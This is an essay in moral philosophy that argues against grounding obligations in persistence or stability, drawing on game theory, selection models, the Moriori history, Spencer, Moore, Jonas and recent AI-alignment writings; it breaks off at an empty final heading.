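# Can Stability or Persistence Ground Moral Obligations?

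## What it means to base ethics on what lasts

A persistence-favouring view in ethics holds that lasting, or helping something to last, makes conduct right. Most moral theories base rightness on other things, such as the welfare or rights of those whom an act affects. Survival matters in those theories too, but for the sake of something else, such as welfare, which the dead do not have. On a persistence-favouring view, survival comes first, and honesty or kindness counts as a virtue only so far as it keeps somebody or something in existence.

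The idea borrows from evolutionary biology, where natural selection favors whatever reproduces itself best, and from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's result depends on what others do. Proponents also trace it to a slogan, credited to Machiavelli, that makes survival a prince's first duty. The slogan circulates without a chapter reference and is best treated as a paraphrase at most. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli drew on his years serving the Florentine republic to advise rulers on how to win and hold a state. Such advice can be sound without any theory of what makes conduct right.

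Under persistence ethics, the bluntest version of the view, conduct that leads to its own elimination is not ethical, however admirable it looks. The usual targets are pacifism (the refusal to fight, even in self-defence), antinatalism (the view that it is wrong to have children) and degrowth (the deliberate shrinking of rich economies). If a country disarms and its neighbours do not, one of them will eventually take its territory, leaving one fewer pacifist country and no less war. A people that stops having children is likewise replaced by peoples that have them. Because the world ends up neither peaceful nor less crowded, the conduct has defeated itself, and by this standard it was never ethical.

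This argument conflates two objections. The first is that pacifism fails at its own goal, and the second is that a failure to last is itself what disqualifies conduct. The first is a fair objection to anyone who disarms in order to bring about a peaceful world, and it needs no new theory of ethics, since a plan that cannot reach its goal is a bad plan on nearly every theory. But it does not apply to a pacifist who refuses to kill because killing wrongs the victim, since her reason does not depend on whether others also refuse. Nor does it apply to an antinatalist whose reason is that nobody can consent to their own birth, and who has not failed if other people go on having children. To condemn these two, a defender of persistence ethics has to rely on the second objection.

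A more ambitious version of the view holds that, over a long enough time, selection removes any conduct that does even slightly worse than a rival, not just suicidal conduct, until only the best strategy remains. Ethical conduct is then the same as strategically rational conduct for persons, cultures and nations alike, and there is no need for ethics as a separate subject. On this view, cooperation survives where it benefits those who cooperate, but systematic self-sacrifice does not survive.

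That conclusion does not follow from the claim that ethical conduct does not eliminate itself. The claim lets us rule out conduct that eliminates itself, but not infer that all other conduct is right, just as a bridge can stand without being a good one. The ambitious version also requires selection to be strict enough to eliminate second-best ways of life, and whether it is that strict is a question of fact.

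People who are drawn to persistence ethics can also find it repugnant. The hopeful reading is that justice and power coincide in the long run, and that freeing slaves, schooling children and opening work to women spread because these reforms made countries richer and stronger. One could test this by looking for moral improvements that weakened the countries that adopted them. Animals are a difficult case for this reading because a dairy cow, for example, cannot strike or bargain, so better treatment for her has to wait until it is profitable for her owner. Anyone who thinks she has a claim to better treatment before then has some reason to doubt that persistence alone grounds moral obligations.

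### Persistence and stability

Persistence here means continuing to exist over time. Organisms, practices, societies and sets of values can all persist. Stability is the tendency of a state to resist change or to be restored after a disturbance. Either can occur without the other. A village with no immunity to a disease may survive for centuries by luck, because no road leads there, but one infected visitor could wipe it out. A forest that recovers from every fire and storm may still be destroyed by a lava flow.

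In *Evolutionary Models and the Normative Significance of Stability*, the philosopher Arnon Levy describes stability as a matter of degree. It depends on how much a system would change if something disturbed it, so we can't judge it by whether the system has in fact changed. Levy also distinguishes stability from equilibrium, a condition in which the forces in a system balance out. A pencil standing on its point is in equilibrium, but it is unstable because the slightest breath would knock it over.

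On Levy's account, a society can be stable against changes in its make-up, such as an influx of people who behave differently, yet fragile against changes in its structure, such as who meets whom, how people learn from one another, and what drives them to change their ways. Stability is also separate from what Levy calls accessibility, which is whether a society can reach a given state from its current one and what that would take. An arrangement that would be stable once in place might therefore still be unreachable.

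Accounts of stability also differ over motives. The political philosopher John Rawls's "stability for the right reasons" requires citizens to uphold their institutions on moral grounds. He contrasted it with a mere balance of power. Levy uses a weaker notion than either, stability of behaviour, which is compatible with any motive. This is the notion that evolutionary models can measure, and it does not distinguish a contented population from a frightened one. Both are stable if they keep behaving as before and would return to that behaviour after a disturbance.

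These distinctions make it unclear how to read the central claim of persistence ethics. The better reading, which a defender will adopt, is that conduct is unethical only if it causes its own elimination. If plain persistence were the test, an earthquake that killed a community would show that its conduct had been unethical, which is absurd. But whether conduct causes its own elimination depends heavily on the surroundings. A disarmed country may fall within a decade among aggressive neighbours but last indefinitely under the protection of a powerful ally. The same refusal to fight would be unethical in the first case and acceptable in the second because of how the neighbours behave.

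### What has to last

An ethics based on what lasts must specify what is supposed to last. Among social things alone, Levy's candidates include individuals, groups, institutions, rules, norms and habits. He settles on the distribution of types of behaviour in a population, such as the share of people who cooperate, partly because the models describe this distribution and partly because institutions can hardly be stable while basic patterns of conduct keep shifting.

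Whether an act is right under persistence ethics depends on what is supposed to persist. A soldier who dies holding a bridge may save his country, in which case his conduct succeeds by the standard of his society's survival but fails by the standard of his own. Under conquest, the opposite can happen. If a country surrenders without a fight, nearly all its citizens may survive and may go on refusing to fight under their new rulers, so the people and their practice of not fighting persist even though the state does not.

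Antinatalism looks like the clearest case of self-elimination, but even here it matters whether we mean the practitioners' family lines or the practice itself. People who have no children leave no descendants, but others can still learn their practice, through what Levy and others call cultural evolution. Celibate religious orders have lasted for many centuries by recruiting other people's children. A practice can therefore outlast its practitioners' family lines as long as other people keep supplying recruits. The orders would end if everyone on earth joined, but asking what would happen if everyone adopted a practice is a different test from asking whether it lasts, and a practice can pass either test while failing the other.

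Some versions of the view move up another level and hold that the ecosystem has to last, with individual animals as its replaceable parts. At every level, the defender must justify choosing that unit over the others. Persistence alone cannot be the reason, because things at all of these levels persist, often at one another's expense.

### Two definitions from game theory

Arguments about what lasts often lean on two technical notions, and the everyday words "equilibrium" and "stable" hide how narrow they are.

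A Nash equilibrium, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies in which no one gains by changing only their own. In symbols, write uᵢ for the payoff to player i, sᵢ* for that player's strategy and s₋ᵢ* for the strategies of everyone else. The combination is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative sᵢ,

uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*).

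The condition concerns one player moving alone. It leaves open whether several players could all do better by moving together.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is a strategy that, once common, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. Write E(s, t) for the payoff to someone who plays s against someone who plays t. Strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every rival strategy t, one of these holds:

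- E(s, s) > E(t, s), or
- E(s, s) = E(t, s) and E(s, t) > E(t, t).

The reason for the two-part form appears if one imagines a large population in which people meet at random and a small fraction ε play t while the rest play s. The average payoffs are

- for s: (1 − ε)E(s, s) + εE(s, t)
- for t: (1 − ε)E(t, s) + εE(t, t).

When ε is tiny, nearly every meeting is with an s-player, so the first terms determine which strategy does better. The rare meetings with t-players matter only if the first terms are equal, and then s must do better in them.

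Every evolutionarily stable strategy gives a Nash equilibrium when everyone plays it, but not every Nash equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. Suppose two neighbours can each stay at home or bring tools to a shared field. If both bring tools, each gains 1; otherwise each gets 0, including anyone who brings tools alone. Everyone staying at home is a Nash equilibrium, because a lone volunteer gains nothing. It is not evolutionarily stable, because if a fraction ε of people start bringing tools, however small, they average ε while those who stay at home average 0, and bringing tools spreads.

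Neither definition refers to whether the outcome is good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a temptation to cheat, suppose two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defection is evolutionarily stable, since E(defect, defect) = 1 and E(cooperate, defect) = 0. Cooperation is not, since a defector among cooperators gets 5 while they get 3. Yet everyone in a population of cooperators gets three times as many points as everyone in a population of defectors.

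The result also depends on the rules of the game. If each act of defection carries a fine of 3 points, the lone defector's payoff falls from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 that cooperators get. Cooperation is then evolutionarily stable, and defection no longer is, because two defectors get −2 each while a cooperator who meets a defector still gets 0. In Levy's terms, the fine is a change of structure. When people can make such a change, the fact that defection was stable under the old rules gives them no reason to keep those rules.

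### Sustainable does not mean good

Owe and Baum (2021) write in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence* that sustainability is "not an inherently ethical concept". It describes how a system behaves over time. In their example, a sprinter's speed is unsustainable because her muscles will tire, but she does nothing wrong by running that fast. In ordinary speech, however, "sustainable" has become a word of praise, which makes it easy to infer that something is right because it can go on.

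Owe and Baum trace the word "sustainable" to a 1713 German treatise on forestry and its modern use to the Brundtland Report of 1987, which called for development that meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Calling something sustainable made sense as praise in those cases because people already had reason to value what was being sustained, namely forests and human lives. Without such an object, the word is not praise. For example, a protection racket is sustainable if it takes little enough from each shop to keep the shops open.

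Owe and Baum therefore ask what should be able to continue, why, for how long, and with how much effort compared with other goals. The reason to keep something going is usually its intrinsic or instrumental value. Something has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps to bring about something else that is worth having. Owe and Baum argue for great efforts to sustain life into the astronomically distant future, but they base this on the value of the lives in question and on the principle that a life counts equally whenever it takes place.

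They add that continuing to exist is a low standard. A society that lived for ever at bare subsistence would meet its needs in every generation, and so satisfy the Brundtland definition, but it would lack nearly everything that could make its future worth wanting. A view that favours persistence has trouble accounting for that loss, because persistence alone gives no reason to rank a miserable future below a flourishing one that lasts equally long.

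### Four claims about persistence

An obligation is something a person must do whether or not they feel like it, and others may fairly hold them to account for it. To ground an obligation is to make it true that the person must act, which differs from explaining why they believe they must. If Anna promises to meet a friend at noon, the promise grounds her obligation to turn up. Her upbringing may explain why she takes promises seriously, but it does not create the obligation.

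Given that distinction, the statement that ethics is based on what lasts separates into four claims. A village in dry country with a custom of sharing water during droughts can illustrate them.

1. Persistence explains moral beliefs. Villages without the custom died out, and the survivors' descendants grew up thinking it right to share.
2. Persistence is prudent to seek. A villager who wants the village to survive has reason to keep the custom going.
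3. Persistence limits what morality can demand. A rule that each household give away all its water would collapse in the first dry summer, so nobody can be under an obligation to uphold it as a lasting custom.
4. Persistence grounds obligation. A villager must share because sharing keeps the village, or the custom itself, in existence.

The dispute is about the grounding claim. Someone can consistently accept the other three and reject it, as many evolutionary biologists and political realists could. The explanatory claim is about what causes moral beliefs, and it would be just as true if those beliefs were mistaken. The prudential claim gives a reason only to people who want the thing to survive, not to a villager who would happily move away. The claim about limits rules out some demands but leaves open which of the rest, if any, bind anybody. Levy gives stability a real role in political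 argument, but still holds that it is not a fundamentally normative notion and that its weight derives from other values.

According to persistence ethics, pacifists will lose, and losing makes their conduct unethical. The second part requires the grounding claim. Much of the view's appeal, however, comes from the other three claims, which are easier to believe. A reader who has accepted a story about extinct villages may not notice when the conclusion changes from what people came to think to what they must do.

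The difference matters when a stranger passing through the village comes to the well during a drought. She will never return and has nothing to trade, so giving her a drink does nothing for the village's survival and very slightly harms it. If the villagers' obligation to share comes from what sharing does for the village, they owe her nothing and, strictly speaking, ought to refuse. If it comes from the fact that a person without water will die, they owe her a drink for the same reason they owe one to each other. A defender of the grounding claim can reply that villages known for turning strangers away eventually suffer for it. That may be true, but the stranger's claim to water would then depend on whether other people find out how the village treated her.

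## Why surviving selection does not make a practice obligatory

The main argument for the grounding claim comes from natural selection:

1. Selection eliminates practices that lower fitness.
2. A practice that selection eliminates cannot be right.
3. So only practices that raise fitness are right.

In this argument, a practice's fitness is how fast it gains or loses followers compared with its rivals. It can gain them because its followers survive and raise children, or because other people copy it. *Persistence Ethics*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, relies on the strictest form of the first premise, in which only the best strategy survives. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued more cautiously that a tribe of loyal, brave people ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat most other tribes, so moral standards would tend to rise as such tribes replaced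 the rest (quoted in Fieser, *Evolution and Ethics*, 2001).

The premises do not fully support the conclusion, because they do not rule out a practice that does not affect fitness, such as burying the dead facing east. The conclusion also does not make any practice obligatory, just as a law that only adults may marry does not require an adult to marry.

### Does selection eliminate what lowers fitness?

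Selection works slowly on small differences. Suppose two practices, A and B, divide a large population between them, and write w_A and w_B for the average number of followers that each follower leaves in the next generation. Each generation multiplies the ratio of A-followers to B-followers by w_A/w_B, so after n generations

ratioₙ = ratio₀ × (w_A/w_B)ⁿ.

If A is 1 per cent worse than B and they start with equal followings, A takes about 458 generations to shrink to one follower for every hundred of B's. At 25 years per generation, that is more than 11,000 years, over twice as long as writing has existed. Human surroundings change over that time, and a practice that is slightly worse in one century may be slightly better in the next.

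The formula also assumes a population large enough for luck to average out. The Moran process, a standard model of small populations, does not. At each step one member dies and a newcomer copies one of the members, with a slight preference for the fitter practice. If a practice 1 per cent fitter than its rival starts with one follower in a village of 50, it dies out more than 97 times in 100. A village can therefore easily lose the fitter practice by chance, and if eliminated practices cannot be right, that practice was wrong even though it was fitter.

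Fitness also depends on who else is around. The Moriori, the indigenous people of the Chatham Islands, used to kill only old male seals, and they left no carcasses on the rocks because these would have deterred other seals from returning. Davis and Solomon report in Te Ara, the New Zealand government's online encyclopedia, that English sealers destroyed the seal colony in the early 1800s. While the islanders had the seals to themselves, their restraint preserved their supply of food and clothing. Once the sealers arrived, every seal the islanders spared was one the sealers could take. The islanders' rule was the same, but it now put them at a disadvantage to people who were destroying the supply that everyone used.

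The result also changes with the length of the test. A practice with a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in any given year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1-in-22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. Unless that yearly chance keeps falling towards zero, the practice will eventually end. Without a time limit, almost nothing anyone has done would count as right. A defender of the test therefore has to set a limit, and persistence gives no reason to prefer fifty years to five thousand.

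### Does elimination show that a practice was wrong?

Even if selection removes a practice because of the practice itself and not through bad luck, it does not follow that the practice was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates morality in the empirical sense, meaning the moral judgments and feelings that people actually have, from morality in the normative sense, meaning how people ought to live. Selection acts on morality in the empirical sense, so it can leave a norm with no followers without settling whether people ought to follow it.

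If elimination made a practice wrong, people could refute their opponents by killing them. A slaveholding state could then make freeing slaves wrong by executing everyone who favoured it.

If dying out makes a practice wrong, it is also hard to say when the practice becomes wrong. Suppose a custom of sparing prisoners begins in 1500, and conquerors kill the last people who keep it in 1800. If the custom becomes wrong only in 1800, nobody is left to act wrongly by following it. If it was wrong from the start, then a man who spared a prisoner in 1600 acted wrongly because of an invasion two centuries later, which he could not have foreseen and which might never have happened.

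A defender may answer that the practice was wrong all along because of whatever flaw led to its elimination. But the defender then has to say what the flaw is. If the flaw is that the practice left its followers to die, their deaths are reason enough to object to it, and the practice's elimination adds no further reason.

Darwin did not think a practice was wrong just because it lowered fitness. He believed, as Fieser notes, that caring for the weak was "highly injurious to the race of man", though the biology behind that belief was poor. But he also said that people could not suppress their sympathy for the weak without damaging the noblest part of their nature, so he thought it would be wrong to stop caring for them.

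### The Moriori and Nunuku's Law

The Moriori are a Polynesian people whose islands lie 767 kilometres south-east of mainland New Zealand. At their peak they numbered about 2,000. After an early period of fighting between their tribes, a chief named Nunuku-whenua forbade killing and the eating of human flesh, a ban known as Nunuku's Law. The law's date is uncertain because Davis and Solomon give inconsistent figures. They put the settlement of the islands at about 1500, but also describe 600 years of peace and place the law 24 generations before 1835. If the settlement date is correct, the law had lasted at most a little over three centuries by 1835.

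That year, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived from Wellington on a European ship, the *Rodney*. The ship made two trips, which Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* entry dates to 17 November and 5 December. The passengers were weak after the crowded voyage, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. When the newcomers turned hostile, about 1,000 Moriori men met in council at Te Awapātiki. The younger men wanted to fight and argued that they outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders replied that the law was a covenant with their gods and that they could not break it. The council decided against killing.

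The invaders walked the islands, claimed the land and killed about 300 people, according to Davis and Solomon. Te Ara's other entry gives a figure of over 200, between a fifth and a sixth of the population, and adds that the invaders enslaved the rest. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, and only 101 Moriori were alive in 1862. Diseases introduced by Europeans caused many of these deaths, and some people died of what the Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair. Survivors were later proud that no Moriori had killed a Māori.

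In 1863 the resident magistrate on the Chatham Islands proclaimed the end of Māori enslavement of the Moriori. Seven years later a land court awarded 97.3 per cent of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, a Māori tribe, on the rule that whoever occupied it in 1840 had the strongest claim. By the time of the award, almost all the Māori had returned to the mainland.

The Moriori still exist, though people who tell this story as a lesson about pacifism often end it with their extinction, and many believed that the last of them died in 1933. In the 2013 census, 738 people listed Moriori as a tribe they belonged to, compared with 35 in 1901. According to the National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures*, the Moriori signed a settlement with the Crown in February 2020 that included an apology and 18 million dollars, and it took legal effect two years later. In their written messages they use a newly coined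 greeting, *me rongo*, which means "with peace".

The selection argument's implications for Nunuku's Law depend on what counts as eliminating it. If a law is eliminated only when nobody upholds it, selection has not eliminated this one, since the Moriori kept it through the conquest and their trust still aims to promote peace. The argument then gives no reason to fault the law, even though this is about as clear an example as history offers of a people suffering because they would not fight. If the test is instead whether Moriori independence or the size of the population lasted, the law failed in 1835 and, by this argument, the elders were wrong to uphold it.

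The implications for the invaders are worse. They soon gained two islands and a captive workforce, and a court later confirmed their title to nearly all the land. A conquering tribe can fully possess the virtues Darwin lists, such as loyalty, courage and readiness to help one's fellows, because none of them concerns the treatment of outsiders. If ethical conduct is just strategically rational conduct, as *Persistence Ethics* claims, then the conquest was ethical because it benefited the invaders.

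A defender could point out that the slavery lasted only 28 years, while the law lasted about three centuries, so the slavery failed the test of time. But then whether it was wrong to enslave the Moriori depends on whether the slavery ended. If the magistrate had done nothing, the slavery would have lasted longer and so done better on the test, while the Moriori would have suffered more.

One can think the younger men were right and still reject the selection argument. People under attack may defend themselves because their lives and freedom matter. That gave the Moriori at Te Awapātiki a reason to fight, though perhaps not a decisive one, since the newcomers had muskets and the Moriori might have lost anyway. The invasion was wrong for the same reason, and would have been just as wrong if the invaders' descendants had kept the islands and their slaves for a thousand years.

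### Spencer's missing premise

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Biology can show, at most, that selection eliminates certain practices. To support a moral conclusion, the selection argument needs the further premise that eliminated practices cannot be right, which is already a moral claim. Hume's point does not prove this claim false, but it does mean that the claim needs an argument that biology alone cannot provide.

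The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", made the most detailed early attempt to connect evolution and ethics in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). As Fieser explains, Spencer thought that more complex animals have more complex conduct, and that ethics deals with the last stage in the evolution of conduct, when large numbers of people have to live close together. Spencer held that more evolved conduct is better, and that the most evolved conduct is peaceful and cooperative.

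Applied to the Chatham Islands, Spencer's standard appears to favour the people who had given up war over the people who enslaved them. The selection argument implies the reverse if fitness is measured by who ended up with the land. "More evolved" in Spencer's sense therefore cannot mean "more likely to win", and a defender of persistence who borrows his premise is adopting a different theory.

Spencer's theory rests on pleasure. He held that good conduct must be tied to pleasure, and that cooperation is good because it lets people satisfy both their own wants and their wish to help others. The change in his views on policy shows this. In *Social Statics* (1851) he opposed state help for people too weak to survive without it, and wrote that "it is best they should die". He later defended a duty to help the sick, the poor and the endangered, because he judged conduct right or wrong by the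 happiness or misery it leads to. He believed in evolution throughout, so evolution alone cannot have determined his view on whether to help them.

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, attacked evolutionary ethics in a lecture at Oxford in 1893. He argued that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do, so learning how our good and bad tendencies evolved gives us no new reason to prefer the good ones. He also complained that "fittest" sounds too much like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on opposing natural selection. He probably went too far, because sympathy also evolved, and someone who acts on it is hardly opposing nature. But his argument about thieves and murderers holds without that conclusion.

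### Could goodness simply be persistence?

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a more general argument, aimed partly at Spencer, in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If someone defines "good" as a natural property, such as being pleasant or being more evolved, we can agree that a thing has that property and still ask, without confusion, whether it is good. Nobody who understands the word "bachelor" can agree that a man is an unmarried adult and then wonder whether he is a bachelor. Moore inferred that "good" does not stand for any natural property, and he called defining it that way the naturalistic fallacy. His argument also applies to persistence, because a person who knows that slavery lasted for thousands of years can still ask whether it was good.

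Later naturalists, who think that moral properties are part of the natural world, found a gap in this argument. Two words can differ in meaning and still name the same thing. People used the word "water" for centuries before anyone knew about hydrogen or oxygen, so they could understand the word and still find it an open question whether water was H₂O, even though it is. In the same way, "good" might name a natural property even though we couldn't learn this from the word's meaning.

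This is a fair reply to Moore, but it shows only that goodness could turn out to be persistence. Chemists could identify water with H₂O because the stuff in rivers, wells and rain turned out to be mostly H₂O, and because its structure explains why it freezes, boils and dissolves salt. To identify goodness with persistence, a defender would first have to show that the two go together. A few mismatches might be tolerable, since people make moral mistakes, just as they once mistook whales for fish. But if long-lasting slavery counts as good and a short-lived act of rescue does not, we would have to give up so many of our clearest moral judgments that it is doubtful whether the theory is still about goodness.

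The defender would then have to show that persistence explains what is good about good things. Cruelty seems bad because of what it does to the victim while it is happening, and knowing whether a cruel custom lasted ten years or a thousand does not help explain why it is bad. Welfare, which is also a natural property on most accounts, explains the badness of cruelty much better. A naturalist who has answered Moore therefore has good reason to identify goodness with welfare.

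In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce argues that the natural facts cited in evolutionary ethics cannot account for the authority of moral demands, which we treat as binding on people whatever they want. He takes this, rather than a fallacy, to be the trouble with evolutionary ethics. On this view, a villager who does not care whether the village lasts has made no mistake that facts about survival could correct. Joyce thinks the problem affects naturalism in general, and he draws sceptical conclusions about morality as a whole. One can resist those conclusions and still agree that a defender of persistence needs to explain why the indifferent villager has an obligation.

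Oliver Curry is more hopeful about evolutionary ethics in *Who's afraid of the naturalistic fallacy?* (2006). He reviews several versions of the supposed fallacy and argues that none of them rules out a view descended from Hume, on which moral values are projections of natural human desires for the common good of society. Evolution explains why people have these desires. If Curry is right, though, the desires ground moral values, and they would do so equally well in a society that was about to end. He also has to specify whose good counts as common, since the invaders of 1835 may have cared a great deal about the good of their own society.

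### The function of ethics

Another way to close the gap is to say what ethics is for. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that our ancestors could live in groups because they cared about one another, but that this altruism was limited and its failures led to conflict. People worked out rules to remedy these failures. On this view, ethics has a function, and a code that performs it better is a better code. In Levy's summary, the arrangements that emerge from this process are good because they solve social problems efficiently and keep a society productive and stable.

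Levy finds this implausible because he thinks functions yield the wrong kind of "ought". He does not argue the point at length, but it is easy to illustrate. A mousetrap ought to snap shut when a mouse touches it, in the sense that a trap that doesn't is a bad trap, but this "ought" puts nobody under an obligation. Similarly, if a caste system's function is to keep labourers obedient, we can say that the labourers ought to obey, meaning that the system works properly when they do, but this does not explain why they must obey.

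Kitcher's case is stronger than that of the caste system because the function he has in mind is worth performing. Most of us want fewer people to suffer because their neighbours ignore them. But that reason for valuing the function does not depend on its being a function. It also counts against using persistence as a standard. The conquest of the Moriori was a very large failure of altruism, so a code that permitted it would be bad by Kitcher's measure however long it lasted.

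### Two recent versions

Vidal (2013) addresses both difficulties about scope in *The Beginning and the End*, a work of speculative philosophy about the universe as a whole. He takes evolutionary ethics to have shown that survival is the most important value, and then asks "survival of what?" and "for how long?" He concludes that the ultimate good is the infinite continuation of the evolutionary process. This avoids an arbitrary time limit, but the goal may be physically impossible, and it is very hard to tell which of two acts does more to further it.

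It also gives little guidance on how people should treat each other. Evolution would continue if humans died out, as long as bacteria remained, and the events of 1835 neither helped nor hindered it. Vidal partly recognises the problem. He concedes that evolutionary values are insufficient for ethics because they only show how to adapt, whatever the circumstances or purpose. He therefore adds what he calls developmental values, such as more rationality and less violence.

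Vidal defends all these values by saying that billions of years of cosmic evolution have proved them. This is the selection argument again, over a longer period. The malaria parasite has also survived a very long period of evolution, and nobody counts this in favour of malaria. Reducing violence is a good aim because of what violence does to people, not because of cosmic evolution. Vidal does say, with reasonable caution, that he takes inspiration from scientific theories and does not claim to deduce absolute moral truths from them, but the values then need some other support.

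Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) give a general account of morality in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They hold that no morality is universal beyond a basic imperative to limit suffering and keep society viable. They compare morality to an operating system that promotes cohesion, stability and survival under particular conditions, and hold that different conditions favour different systems. Their main example is the abandonment or killing of old people in some societies that faced chronic scarcity. They note that the practice was adaptive, and that the people concerned thought it necessary and even virtuous. They say the question of which conduct is more moral has "no invariant answer".

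That conclusion does not follow from the example. These societies' approval of the killing is a fact about morality in the empirical sense, and any benefit to the group is a fact about fitness. Neither fact settles whether the killing was justified. The variation between societies also does not show that there is no common principle behind it. A doctor who gives different patients different drugs may be following one principle, and a principle such as "save as many lives as you can" could permit leaving an old man behind in a famine and forbid it in a year of plenty.

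Sornette and colleagues include limiting suffering in their minimum, which makes their view more humane than the bare selection argument. But limiting suffering can conflict with viability. A group might survive a hard winter more easily without its old people, but still be able to get through with them if everyone ate less. Killing them would make the group more secure, but that does not settle whether their children should do it.

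## What survival and stability can contribute to a moral argument

The best argument for persistence is that people must be alive to keep a promise, raise a child or cure a disease. Whatever else they value, they have reason to ensure that someone survives to pursue it. A monk and a revolutionary may disagree about nearly everything else, but they share this reason. The argument does not rely on natural selection.

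The argument is strongest when it concerns humanity as a whole. People can recover from most mistakes, but not from extinction, which would also end any chance of discovering that present values are wrong. A generation that is unsure what is worth doing therefore has good reason to leave successors who might find out.

### Jonas and the duty to continue humanity

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) turned this thought into a principle of conduct. He argued that earlier moral codes dealt with people who were alive at the same time, and took humanity's existence for granted because people had no means of threatening it. Modern technology has effects that spread across the planet, accumulate and often cannot be undone. People could therefore now have an obligation to protect the existence of humanity, "the very premise of all obligation". Jonas's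 imperative is to act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed it mainly to governments, since the actions of private individuals rarely have such far-reaching effects.

Jonas did not think logic could prove this imperative. He saw no contradiction in humanity coming to an end, or in people alive now gaining happiness in ways that keep later generations from existing. Yet he held that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness. Theis (2019) explains in *The Ethics of Responsibility* that Jonas thought only metaphysics could justify the step from "is" to "ought".

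Jonas set out the metaphysics in a later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*. According to Chernilo's *Responsibility* (2017), Jonas argued that every living thing works to keep itself alive, so its continued existence is already a value for it. Jonas also considered the capacity to have purposes good in itself, and concluded that beings with purposes ought to exist. His model of obligation was a parent's care for a child, which comes so naturally that it needs no moral law.

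Chernilo finds something naive, and even troubling, in this direct appeal to nature. A tapeworm also works to keep itself alive, but its host has no duty to help. The example of the child is more convincing, but a baby who already exists can suffer and needs care, which is enough to explain what its parents owe it. This does not show that there must always be babies. Jonas conceded that nothing could have commanded the creation of human beings, yet he held that once humanity exists, it is committed to continuing. It is hard to see why existing should make that difference.

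Even Jonas wanted more than bare persistence, since he asked for "genuine" human life and a humanity worthy of the name.

### Is it contradictory to value extinction?

In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Hou and Green (2023) propose five values for developers of AI systems to work towards: human survival, the continuation of the species over generations, society, education and truth. These values apply to humanity as a group, so a soldier may die for others, and not everyone has to have children. Survival comes first because people have to survive before they can flourish. Hou and Green argue that rejecting any of the five is absurd, because acting on the opposite value would lead to extinction. They consider it a contradiction to value extinction, because humans are the only organisms known to make moral evaluations, so their extinction would end valuing itself.

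Someone can judge today, without contradiction, that it would be better if nobody were around later to judge anything. Similarly, the members of a club can validly vote to dissolve it, even though the club will never hold another vote. The opinion that extinction would be better may be terrible, but if so, that is because of what extinction would destroy. Jonas, whom Hou and Green cite in support, had already denied any contradiction.

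Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, outlines three main positions on whether human extinction would be bad. The first is that it is bad only if the way it happens is bad, for instance because people die in pain. The second adds the loss of everything that future people would have enjoyed and achieved. The third is that extinction would be better than humanity continuing to exist. Their supporters disagree about what is valuable, and logic alone cannot settle that.

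### Why a precondition is not a source

Our reason to survive comes from what we can do and enjoy while we are alive. Survival is as necessary for cruelty as for kindness, since a torturer has to be alive too. If survival were good in itself because good things depend on it, it would also be bad in itself because bad things depend on it.

The precondition argument also shows only that somebody should survive, not that any particular nation, dynasty or custom should. If a pacifist country falls to its neighbours, plenty of people remain who can write books and nurse the sick. The conquest may still be a disaster because of the killing and the loss of freedom, but it does not remove the precondition of all value. The argument therefore gives little support to persistence ethics, whose main examples concern one people replacing another.

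The argument also justifies pursuing survival only as far as doing so serves other values. If p is a society's chance of surviving the next century, V is how good life there would be if it did, and extinction counts as zero, then the expected value of the century is p × V. If p is 0.90 and V is 100, the expected value is 90. A security programme that raised p to 0.95 but lowered V to 90, by spying on everyone and jailing critics, would reduce the expected value to 85.5 and so do more harm than good. A milder programme that also raised p to 0.95 but lowered V only to 98 would increase the expected value to 93.1.

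Someone who gives survival strict priority has to accept both programmes, including the harsher one even if it lowered V to 1. Hou and Green are right that people have to survive before they can flourish, but that doesn't make survival more important than flourishing. A baker has to buy flour before making bread, but the flour is not worth more than the bread. Survival can still justify large sacrifices because a long future could contain much that is worth having, but raising p would achieve nothing if V were zero.

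### Stability as one good among others

Levy gives stability two legitimate roles in political argument. One is as a good to weigh against others. Instability can cause material hardship and psychological distress, and it makes planning difficult for individuals and institutions. A farmer will hesitate to plant olive trees, which take years to bear a full crop, on land that a new government may seize next spring. People also have to insure themselves against instability, perhaps by hoarding food or keeping savings abroad, which is a further burden. How much people suffer depends on who they are and how fast things change. Too much stability can also do harm, because societies have to adapt. If a river shrinks, the people along it may need new rules for sharing the water.

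Levy leaves open whether stability has value of its own or only affects the value of an arrangement's other features. The difference matters when the arrangement is bad. A serf under a secure lord can at least plan, since he knows what he will owe at the next harvest. If stability has value of its own, that security counts slightly in favour of serfdom. If stability only affects the value of other features, the lord's security makes serfdom worse, because the serf's children can expect the same life. Both views are probably partly right, since a serf may benefit from predictable dues while suffering from a system he cannot escape.

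On either view, a reformer should consider the harm upheaval causes. But most of that harm occurs during the years of change, whereas serfdom harms every generation.

### Stability as a limit on what to aim at

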